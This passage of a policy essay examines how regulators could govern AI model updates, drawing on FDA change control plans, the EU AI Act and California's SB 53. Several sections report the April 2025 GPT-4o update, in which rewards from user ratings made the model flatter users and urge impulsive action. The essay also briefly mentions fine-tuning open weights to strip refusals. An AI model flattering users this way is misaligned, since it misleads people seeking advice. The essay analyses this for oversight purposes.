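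The statute also requires the changed device to stay within its intended use. In another of FDA's examples, software helps primary care providers assess skin lesions, and its plan lets the maker add smartphones and tablets whose cameras meet a set standard. The maker cannot use the same plan to release a version for patients, because patients using the software on their own would face risks that the plan does not cover.

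### How much worse an update may be

A retrained model will rarely be better at everything, so a plan needs to specify how much worse it can acceptably get. The usual method is a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the new version could plausibly be worse than the old one by more than a preset margin.

Suppose a company tests both versions of a detector on the same *n* patients, all of whom have the disease. The new version finds *b* patients whom the old one missed, and misses *c* patients whom the old one found. The estimated change in sensitivity is

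d = (b − c) / n

and its standard error is approximately

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

If the plan sets a margin of *M*, the company may release the new version only if

d − 1.96 × SE > −M.

The left side is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, roughly the worst change that fits the data.

In a hypothetical test, the margin is five percentage points and the test group has 400 patients. The old version finds 352 of them (88%) and the new version finds 348 (87%), with 16 patients newly found and 20 newly missed. The estimated change is −1.0 points and the lower bound is −3.9, so the company can release the update. With only 100 patients and the same rates, the lower bound would be −6.9 and the update would fail.

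A small test therefore counts against the company. A rule that blocks only significantly worse updates does the reverse and rewards small tests.

The FDA gives a similar example without the numbers. A company wants to retrain a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The company's plan requires the retrained monitor to produce significantly fewer false alarms and keep its sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's.

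An update to Fibresolve, made under an authorized plan, shows how much depends on the margin. The software helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, from CT scans. Its second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The team included staff from IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

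The new version found 37 of the 83 patients, three more than the old one. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 points (confidence interval −1.2 to +9.1) and specificity by 1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7). The preset margin was ten points, so the update passed easily, but both intervals include zero, so it may not have been better than the old version.

A ten-point margin is wide for a device that started with a sensitivity of 41%. A true fall to 32% would have been within the margin, but the new version would have missed more than a fifth of the patients the old version found. The plan also required the new version to meet the original device's targets, including a sensitivity significantly above 30%. This fixed minimum gives patients some of the protection that the wide margin does not.

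Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues used the same 300 patients that the company had used to test the original device. Reusing the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but a test becomes easier to pass if developers learn from it each time they use it. The FDA asks companies that reuse test data how they will prevent this. AI developers face the same problem with public benchmarks, whose questions can end up in a model's training data.

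Repeated updates again create a risk of drift. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this "bio-creep" and simulates it under several approval policies. Performance regularly declined under policies that did not control the overall rate of mistaken approvals. Two policies that did control it limited the drift while still approving most of the useful updates. Although this was only a simulation, it suggests that a regulator can limit drift and still allow the product to change.

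FDA's comparison with the original device serves the same purpose. The statute adds another safeguard for 510(k) applications. If the predicate has a change control plan, the new device must match the version FDA reviewed, not one the maker has since updated. The updated version can become a predicate only after FDA clears it in a later application.

### Few devices have one

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. The public documents often omit parts of the plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 90% of the plans had a public list of modifications, 83% a modification protocol and 72% an impact assessment.

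Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a missed opportunity and say the barriers remain unidentified. One likely barrier is that a company must know what it will want to change before it sells the device. Another may be that the rules leave the hard technical choices to the company. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, complain that American and European regulators tell manufacturers what they must do, but not which measurements should trigger an update or a rollback, or what performance is acceptable.

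Afdideh and colleagues built decision rules for approving updates and tried them on software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version had a sensitivity of 72.3%, which became the fixed reference for later versions. The rules rejected any version below 65% and sent a version to clinicians for review if it fell more than 1.5 points below the reference. One retrained model scored 70.2%, which was well above the 65% floor but 2.1 points below the reference, so it was flagged for review. A separate alarm covered the version already in use, which can start to fail while its replacement is still being tested. The thresholds were only illustrative, and the team deliberately corrupted some of the data to see whether the rules would respond.

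### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, is a good test of whether such a plan could work for a general-purpose model, because the update went wrong in public and OpenAI explained in detail how it had decided to release it.

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

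OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published that Friday, traces the fault to training. In reinforcement learning, a set of reward signals scores the model's answers, and the model learns to write answers that score higher. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor answers that agree with the user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

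The update had mostly done well in OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update.

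Some of the expert testers who talk to each new OpenAI model before release warned that the update's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' vague unease against good scores and positive reactions from users. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

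### What a plan would have had to specify

A description of modifications would have listed the new reward signal, the changes to memory and the newer data, along with the effect OpenAI expected each to have. This part would have been easy to write, since OpenAI planned the changes itself.

The impact assessment addresses the actual fault most directly. FDA asks how changes affect one another and what they do together, and OpenAI's changes went wrong in combination. Someone required to answer those questions in writing might have noticed that a reward for pleasing users could work against the signal that discouraged flattery. But they might also have written that the risk was low, which the A/B test seemed to confirm.

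The modification protocol would have made the biggest difference if it had included a test for sycophancy. The test could use the non-inferiority formula with the sign reversed, because here an increase is bad. Suppose OpenAI had written 1,000 prompts in which a user describes a bad idea and hopes for praise, and had allowed sycophantic answers to increase by at most two percentage points. The old version flatters the user 100 times and the new one 108 times, with 44 prompts getting worse and 36 getting better. The estimated increase of 0.8 points could easily be chance, but the upper end of the confidence interval is 2.6 points, so the update fails. With 4,000 prompts and the same rates, the upper end would be 1.7 points and the update would pass.

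Testing with prompts costs much less than testing with patients, so a developer could afford the larger test. Choosing the prompts is harder, because nobody can draw a representative sample of everything people ask ChatGPT, whereas IMVARIA knew that it needed CT scans from patients with suspected lung disease. The margin is also difficult to set. If each of the 500 million weekly users asked one question like those in the test, a two-percentage-point increase would mean 10 million more sycophantic answers a week.

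A chatbot also has many more behaviors to keep from getting worse than Fibresolve, whose main test covered sensitivity and specificity. Suppose an update makes nothing worse and has a 95% chance of passing any one test. It would have about a 90% chance of passing two independent tests, but only a 0.6% chance of passing 100. To have a 90% chance of passing all 100, it would need a 99.9% chance on each, which would require much larger tests or wider margins. Requiring a chatbot to be no worse at anything would stop nearly every update, so someone has to decide which behaviors matter most.

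A plan that listed only the tests OpenAI was already using would not have caught the fault, because the update did well on them. It could even have made a bad decision more likely, because OpenAI's managers were free to act on the testers' unease, but under a plan with only numerical pass marks that unease would not have counted. A bigger A/B test would not have helped either if it still measured whether users liked the answers. Nor would more tests with malicious users, since the people harmed by sycophancy were using the product normally.

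A plan could give the testers' judgment a formal role, for example by requiring a release to wait for an investigation if several of them report a problem. OpenAI has since promised something similar. It said it would treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good, and that it would add sycophancy tests to the process. These are sensible changes, but they are company policy, and OpenAI can drop them without a regulator's approval.

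The failure was foreseeable. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. An outside reviewer could have gone through the Model Spec and asked for a test of each important behavior in it. A published description of good behavior could therefore partly substitute for a declared intended use, and a plan could require each update to keep the model within that description. But the developer writes the description and can change it, so a regulator would have to approve changes to the document as well as to the model.

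OpenAI could not have learned from such a document how people were using the product. The company said people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. A flattering answer does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication than to someone naming a cat. The risk can therefore rise while the model stays the same, and a plan triggered only by software changes would miss the increase. A separate alarm for the version in use, like the one in AEGIS, would be more useful here if it tracked what people were asking about.

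The plan would also have covered what to tell users. FDA recommends that the labelling describe each change and the device's current performance. OpenAI did not proactively announce the April update because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had included too little information.

The case for approving a plan for future changes, instead of requiring a new application for each one, is strong for products like this. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. FDA took 79 days to clear Viz.ai's second product, which was quick. Five consecutive reviews of that length would have taken 395 days. A regulator that reviewed every update before release would leave users with old versions for months, including versions with known faults.

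### When frontier developers test again

Frontier developers already have rules for when to repeat safety tests, set out in their safety frameworks, the policies that define which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. In its October 2024 framework, Anthropic committed to a new full assessment when a model had become notably more capable, which it defined as a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or when six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods had built up. Effective computing power also accounts for more efficient training methods. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

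OpenAI updated its own framework on 15 April 2025, ten days before it finished releasing the sycophantic model. The framework covered every new frontier model, but it covered smaller updates only if they brought an unexpected and significant gain in capability.

These triggers resemble a change control plan in one useful way, since the developer decides in advance when it must test again. But they are designed to detect models that have become more capable, and the April update made GPT-4o worse without necessarily making it more capable. Testing it again would probably not have helped, because the frameworks test for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a model can pass all those tests and still encourage someone to make a terrible decision.

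California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must state the model's intended uses, but developers can describe these as broadly as they like and don't have to test the model for each one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

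The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a change qualifies. A company that expected an update to be subtle, as OpenAI did in April 2025, could reasonably conclude that it did not have to publish a report. Even if it published one, the report would probably not list sycophancy among the catastrophic risks, which the law defines as deaths or serious injuries to more than 50 people or damage of more than $1 billion.

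Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. A developer that wrote a good change control plan into its framework would therefore take a legal risk by ignoring the plan. The penalty may also give developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. FDA avoids this problem by refusing to authorize a plan that is too vague to test, but California does not approve frameworks before they take effect.

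### Changes that nobody can describe in advance

Critics of change control plans for frontier AI can object that developers do not know what a new model will be able to do, and the same objection applies to medical devices. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, the plans allow only changes that a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies for approval, and makers of innovative AI often cannot anticipate them.

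In a second version of FDA's hospital monitor example, the company retrains the software and discovers that it can now predict instability before it begins. The company wants to advertise this, but its plan has no method for testing predictions, so it must submit a new application. This works reasonably well for a monitor because the company controls what appears on the screen and what it tells hospitals. But a chatbot's users can discover a new ability on the day of release, even if the developer hasn't noticed it.

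One reply is that a plan can specify the tests and limits without specifying the changes. FDA moves slightly in this direction by suggesting that makers of devices that update themselves set "boundaries or guardrails" on what the automatic updates can do. A plan for a general-purpose model could allow any update that stayed within set limits on sycophancy, dangerous medical advice and help with weapons. An update that crossed a limit would go to the regulator for a full review. The limits would have to cover dangerous gains in ability as well as losses.

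I find no way around one cost of this approach.

A regulator that approves open-ended changes in advance doesn't know what will change, so it has to rely entirely on having chosen the right tests. FDA can accept a short list of tests for a planned change because the manufacturer's plan describes what the change is meant to do, which shows where it is likely to go wrong. Tests for open-ended changes have to cover a much wider range of possible failures.

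The reply works well against dangers that people know how to measure. A regulator does not need to predict how a model will become better at helping with weapons if it can reliably detect the improvement. But the reply works badly when nobody is measuring a danger, and the GPT-4o update shows that this can happen even when the developer has already discussed it. Open-ended testing by experts and a quick way to withdraw an update would still be necessary. OpenAI finished withdrawing the April update about five days after its release began, which was fast enough for a fault that users could see and complain about. A withdrawal that slow would not help if a model had already given someone instructions for a weapon, or if its weights were public.

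Change control plans therefore suit updates to an existing model better than new generations of models. Developers build a new generation largely to gain abilities the old one lacked, and a plan written for the old one would include few relevant tests. The line between an update and a new generation is blurry, but a plan could draw it by limiting how far the model may change from the version the regulator originally reviewed. Once the model passed that limit, the developer would have to apply again, even if the latest update was small.

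## The EU AI Act, a law for all sectors built on product safety rules

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is the fullest attempt so far to apply product safety methods to AI in every sector. It belongs to a family of EU laws that also covers toys, lifts and medical devices. Under these laws, the maker checks its product against the legal requirements before selling it, a process called conformity assessment. For riskier products, the maker must hire a notified body, an independent testing organization authorized by a government, to do the check. A European medical device therefore normally reaches the market without review by a public agency like FDA.

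The Act bans a few uses of AI and places most of its obligations on "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that existing safety law requires a third party to assess. This includes most AI medical devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* notes that only a narrow group of devices, which makers can certify themselves, may not be high-risk. A system can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, education and law enforcement.

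### Duties that follow from a purpose

The Act defines a system's intended purpose much as American law defines intended use. The definition includes the context and conditions in which the provider intends people to use the system. The provider is normally the company that develops the system and offers it under its own name.

Most of the high-risk rules refer to the system's intended purpose. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the risks of using the system for its intended purpose and also estimate the risks under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It must test the system against metrics and thresholds that it chose beforehand to suit the intended purpose.

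The misuse clause goes further than FDA did when it reviewed the stroke software ContaCT and assumed that radiologists would keep reading every scan. Before selling such a product, a provider under the Act should consider that some doctors will take the absence of an alert as an all-clear.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. The Act does not explicitly require an experiment to test whether the overseers catch the system's errors. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyze data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and to use the findings to update its risk management.

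### Changes planned in advance

A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system after sale must assess it again, because the law treats the result as a new system. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. *Recital 128* (2024), part of the Act's preamble, gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

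Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation.

This resembles FDA's change control plans, but it is safer to call those plans a parallel than a source. FDA proposed its idea in 2019, and the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, so borrowing was possible. However, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, traces substantial modification to the "Blue Guide", the Commission's handbook on product rules. Roughly, the handbook treats a change as substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk.

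FDA reads a change control plan and can refuse it. Under the Act, a notified body would see the plan for most medical devices, but the makers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, notes that biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that may need an outside body. A company that sells recruitment software can therefore write its own list of permitted changes and approve it. CERRE observes that providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider that conducts that assessment itself has an obvious reason to define it very broadly, although market surveillance authorities can challenge the result later.

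CERRE illustrates the boundary with a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer also uses the software to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of applicants' videos, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the software on the past year's applications, which could shift its accuracy between demographic groups, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist without changing the code. The vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. Each of these changes could affect who gets a job interview, and whether it counts as a substantial modification depends heavily on what the first assessment anticipated.

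A second example from CERRE shows a gap common to change control plans. A hospital uses software from one vendor to score patients' risk before surgery. A ward monitor from another vendor uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The first vendor recalibrates its software on newer patients, as its plan allows, and the scores become more accurate for elderly people. But the monitor's maker tested it with the old scores. If some patients now fall into a lower risk class, the monitor will wait longer before calling a nurse for them, even though nobody has changed the monitor. Both vendors may have followed the rules. This arrangement is normal with general-purpose models, because one update can reach every product that uses the model.

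CERRE wants guidance from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, to leave routine updates outside the regime. As a possible backstop, it suggests checking periodically whether many small changes have together become a substantial one. Apple and Microsoft were among the members that supported or gave input to the series in which the paper appeared, and the light treatment of updates would suit them. The backstop is still a good idea because it addresses the same drift that comparison with the original device prevents in American plans.

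### A chapter for models without a purpose

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their intended use, so it barely addressed models that could screen job applicants, write poems and explain a blood test. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the EU's legislators were still negotiating.

The Council and Parliament added a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models to the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Without that chapter, treating every model that someone might use for recruitment as high-risk would have made developers manage the risks of thousands of uses they had not chosen, while treating none as high-risk would have left the work to companies that build products from models they cannot inspect.

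The chapter defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because generality can't be measured directly, the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give a rule of thumb. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

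The Act places stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below that threshold, for instance because very many businesses use them. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to elicit harmful behavior, and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

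Training compute is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before anyone has used the model. But it measures effort, so a compute threshold, like the threshold in *Certified Safe*, will miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. Regulators can also infer from a figure of 10²⁵ operations that a model should be tested, but unlike an intended purpose, the figure doesn't show them what to test for.

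The Code of Practice, a voluntary document drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025, fills much of that gap. Signatories that develop models with systemic risk must always examine four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other dangers. The list partly serves the purpose that a declared use serves for a medical device. Developers can use it to decide where to look for harm, but it includes no standard for judging how well the model does what people use it for.

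The general-purpose chapter also lacks the central feature of approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it, since a developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model. The Commission can demand information, conduct its own evaluation of the model and ultimately order its withdrawal, but it has to act after release or persuade the developer beforehand.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

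The first difficulty Carpenter and Ezell identified in regulating frontier AI was defining the product, since models keep changing. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) settle this by starting a model's lifecycle at its large pre-training run, the long first stage in which it learns from huge amounts of data. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the final guidelines with an earlier version, anything the original developer does to the model afterwards is part of the same lifecycle and never creates a new model, whether it happens before or after release and even if it is fine-tuning for a specialized task.

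By that logic, all the versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained from the same starting point, including the sycophantic one, were the same model. Regulators therefore don't have to argue over whether each update creates a new model. But the developer also never has to apply again after an update, as a device maker would, so oversight of updates depends entirely on the developer's continuing duties.

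Other companies can become providers if they modify someone else's model in a way that significantly changes its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

A hypothetical example gives a sense of scale. A common estimate of training compute is

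operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments that the model reads in training. A model with 400 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵. Suppose a health company fine-tunes the whole model on a billion tokens of medical text, the equivalent of several thousand books. That takes 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, one five-thousandth of the threshold. To become the provider of a general-purpose model, the company would have to train it on more than 5 trillion tokens.

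If the company does not know how much computing power the original developer used and cannot estimate it, the fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The company would reach that threshold by training on roughly 1.4 trillion tokens. A company that trained on 2 trillion tokens would therefore become a provider only if it could not estimate the original figure.

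The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as deliberate, saying that companies should become providers by modifying a model only in exceptional circumstances. There is a good case for this, because thousands of small firms fine-tune models, usually for harmless reasons, and making each of them document and assess a whole model would be expensive and add little safety. Firms that do exceed the threshold are responsible only for their modification.

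But the amount of training is a poor measure of how much more dangerous a model has become. Someone who downloads a model's weights can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of the original computing power. The indicative test would not make that person a provider. They might still count as one under the broader legal test, since removing safeguards can significantly change a model's systemic risk. But a regulator would have to find them and argue the case without relying on the compute threshold.

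### Purpose returns with the product

Intended purpose matters again when a company turns the model into a product. Under Article 25, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it doesn't change the model. A tool that sends CVs to a chatbot with a fixed prompt and returns a ranked shortlist would be such a system. The Act thus sets one group of duties for the model and another for its uses, roughly as the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed in 2023.

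The division is less clear when nobody builds a product. CERRE describes a company that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. Personnel staff still choose candidates themselves, but some ask the assistant to summarize CVs or compare applicants' skills. It is unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. A strict answer would turn a great many employers into AI providers, while a lenient one would leave a common way of screening applicants outside the high-risk rules. Agents, which plan and act with little supervision, are even harder to classify, because an agent might start sorting job applicants as a step toward another goal without anyone having decided to use it for that.

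The company building the product also needs facts about the model that only its developer has. The 2026 amendment specifies what the original provider must share when someone turns its system into a high-risk one, including known failures and access for testing, and providers that refuse can be fined. A provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. Customers may ignore that statement, so it protects the provider more reliably than the public.

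The same amendment solves the problem of missing purpose in a different way. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems that their makers intend for this use. It also covers systems intended for other uses if they lack adequate safeguards and their design or capabilities make such output "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical modification.

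This rule is a promising substitute for intended purpose, because the regulator only has to name an outcome and ask whether the developer took reasonable steps to prevent it. It works here because people can recognize the forbidden output on sight. A similar rule for bad medical advice would be much harder to write, because the right answer depends on the patient.

### Updates and incidents under the Code of Practice

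The Code of Practice contains the closest thing in EU law to a change control plan for frontier models. A developer that signs its safety chapter gives the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk at about the time of the model's release. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the explanation. The cause can be more training, new tools, more computation for each answer, a change in how people use the model, or a serious incident with a similar model. If the developer is making the change itself, it must finish a full new risk assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must in any case send an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions,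 for example if nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is less than a month away.

The Code covers changes in use, which improves on a plan that only software changes trigger. For example, OpenAI noticed ChatGPT's users shifting toward seeking deeply personal advice, and under the Code that shift could be a reason to reassess.

But it probably would not have stopped the GPT-4o update. The duty depends on systemic risk, and sycophancy is not one of the four dangers that developers must always examine. OpenAI expected only subtle changes, so it could have concluded in good faith that its explanation still held. Developers also set their own pass marks.

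The Code has a rough counterpart to the FDA's predicate. Developers can do less testing if a new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one they have already fully assessed. To qualify, the new model must generally score no higher than the old one on quick tests of relevant capabilities, such as dangerous biology.

After a serious incident, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm. It is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

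| Harm | First report under the Code |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Developers must send further reports at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must report even if the model contributed only indirectly, and harm to health includes mental health. A suicide after long conversations with a flattering chatbot could therefore be reportable, although sycophancy is not on the list of dangers.

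These deadlines resemble those in EU device law, which gives manufacturers 2 days to report a serious threat to public health, 10 days for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents. The Act uses the same three periods for high-risk systems. Such reporting depends on the developer learning of the incident. A hospital knows which device was attached to a patient who died, but a chatbot's developer may never learn what happened to a user after a conversation ended.

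### What applies in late 2026

The product safety half of the Act has taken effect more slowly than the chapter on general-purpose models, even though it had decades of practice behind it. The general-purpose chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

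The high-risk rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The official explanation is that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready.

A provider that follows an official EU standard gets a legal presumption that it complies with the Act. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, and the European Parliament research service reports that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. By then the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points developers of those models to the Code of Practice, but following the Code does not bring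 the same presumption.

The postponement also gives companies a reason not to improve their products. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and new units of the same type share the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030. A private company that sells a mediocre recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged for years, but takes on all the duties if it significantly redesigns the tool. The rule will encourage companies in other industries to leave their products unchanged, as many device makers already do.

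The amendment strengthened supervision elsewhere by giving the AI Office sole responsibility for enforcing the Act on systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The Office can inspect company premises, demand access to systems and impose fines. Medical devices are among the exceptions and stay with national authorities, even if the same company makes both the device and the model.

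### The dispute over medical devices

Medical device makers have spent much of the past year trying to get their products taken out of the Act. These products fall under Section A of its Annex I, so the high-risk requirements apply to them directly, in addition to device law. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B, and the other requirements have to come through each sector's own legislation.

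In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changing that annex as part of a plan to simplify device law, the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* explains that the change would move devices to Section B and so exempt them from most of the Act. Parliament backed the same move in its position on the Omnibus on 26 March 2026, by a large majority according to Medical Device Network.

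The industry association MedTech Europe argued in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that device law already requires manufacturers to address the risks of their software and is the natural place for any further AI requirements. Opponents doubted that those requirements would be added. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* warned that devices would keep the high-risk label but lose the safeguards that come with it. MedTech Europe conceded that for a period neither set of rules might clearly apply.

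The critics prevailed, and the final text moved only machinery to Section B, leaving medical devices where they were. As a compromise, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which of the Act's requirements can be limited because a sector's own law gives at least equal protection. That seems the better way to remove duplication, since the Commission has to identify the equivalent safeguard before removing the original one.

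The Commission's separate reform of device law could still take medical devices out of the Act. In September 2026, as EU health ministers prepared to meet, TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of technical inspection companies, warned of this in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). Its members earn money from testing products, so they have an interest in keeping the requirements.

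## Testing people and AI together

The FDA's review of the stroke software ContaCT relied on a radiologist reading every scan, so patients' safety depended on the doctors as well as the software. In the seventh of their ten principles of good machine learning practice, regulators ask makers to test doctors and software together. The 2021 version, quoted in Healthcare IT News' *FDA releases ML practice guidelines*, emphasizes the "Human-AI team" instead of the model in isolation.

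IMDRF's 2025 version is more specific. It says makers should assess the device in the setting where people will use it. Where relevant, those people include patients and caregivers as well as professionals. Makers should consider how skilled the users are, whether they understand the output and its limits, how much the device does on its own, and whether people might rely on it too much. The principle covers foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, but it does not prescribe an experiment or a pass mark.

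### Wrong advice and missing alerts

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments on doctors who use diagnostic AI. In one, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions and included far more errors than real products make, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

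A missing alert can mislead people too. In a second experiment, ten British breast-screening readers judged 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. FDA warned about this danger in its 2022 letter on stroke software. The study was small, and its test set was designed to contain many AI errors.

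Good software can also achieve less in a hospital than its test results suggest. In Viz.ai's comparison on old scans, specialists heard about a stroke 51 minutes sooner on average. Sánchez describes a later randomized trial at four stroke centers, in which similar software, combined with group messaging, got clot removal started about 11 minutes sooner. The two figures measure different things, since a specialist who gets an early alert still has to assemble a team and prepare the patient, but the time until treatment starts is closer to what matters to the patient.

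### Reader studies and the MASAI trial

The usual way to test a human-AI team is a reader study. The maker collects old cases with known answers, and several clinicians judge the same cases with and without the software, often with a gap so that they forget what they saw. Because each clinician is compared with themselves, differences in skill mostly cancel out.

*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that readers' sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79% when they used one mammography AI product, while the time per case barely changed. Reader studies are fairly quick and put no patient at risk. However, the test cases usually include far more cancers than ordinary screening, and the readers know that nobody's treatment depends on their answers.

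A randomized trial in clinical practice avoids both problems. The largest for breast screening is the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Sweden normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram for risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the low-scoring mammograms, and two read the highest-scoring ones.

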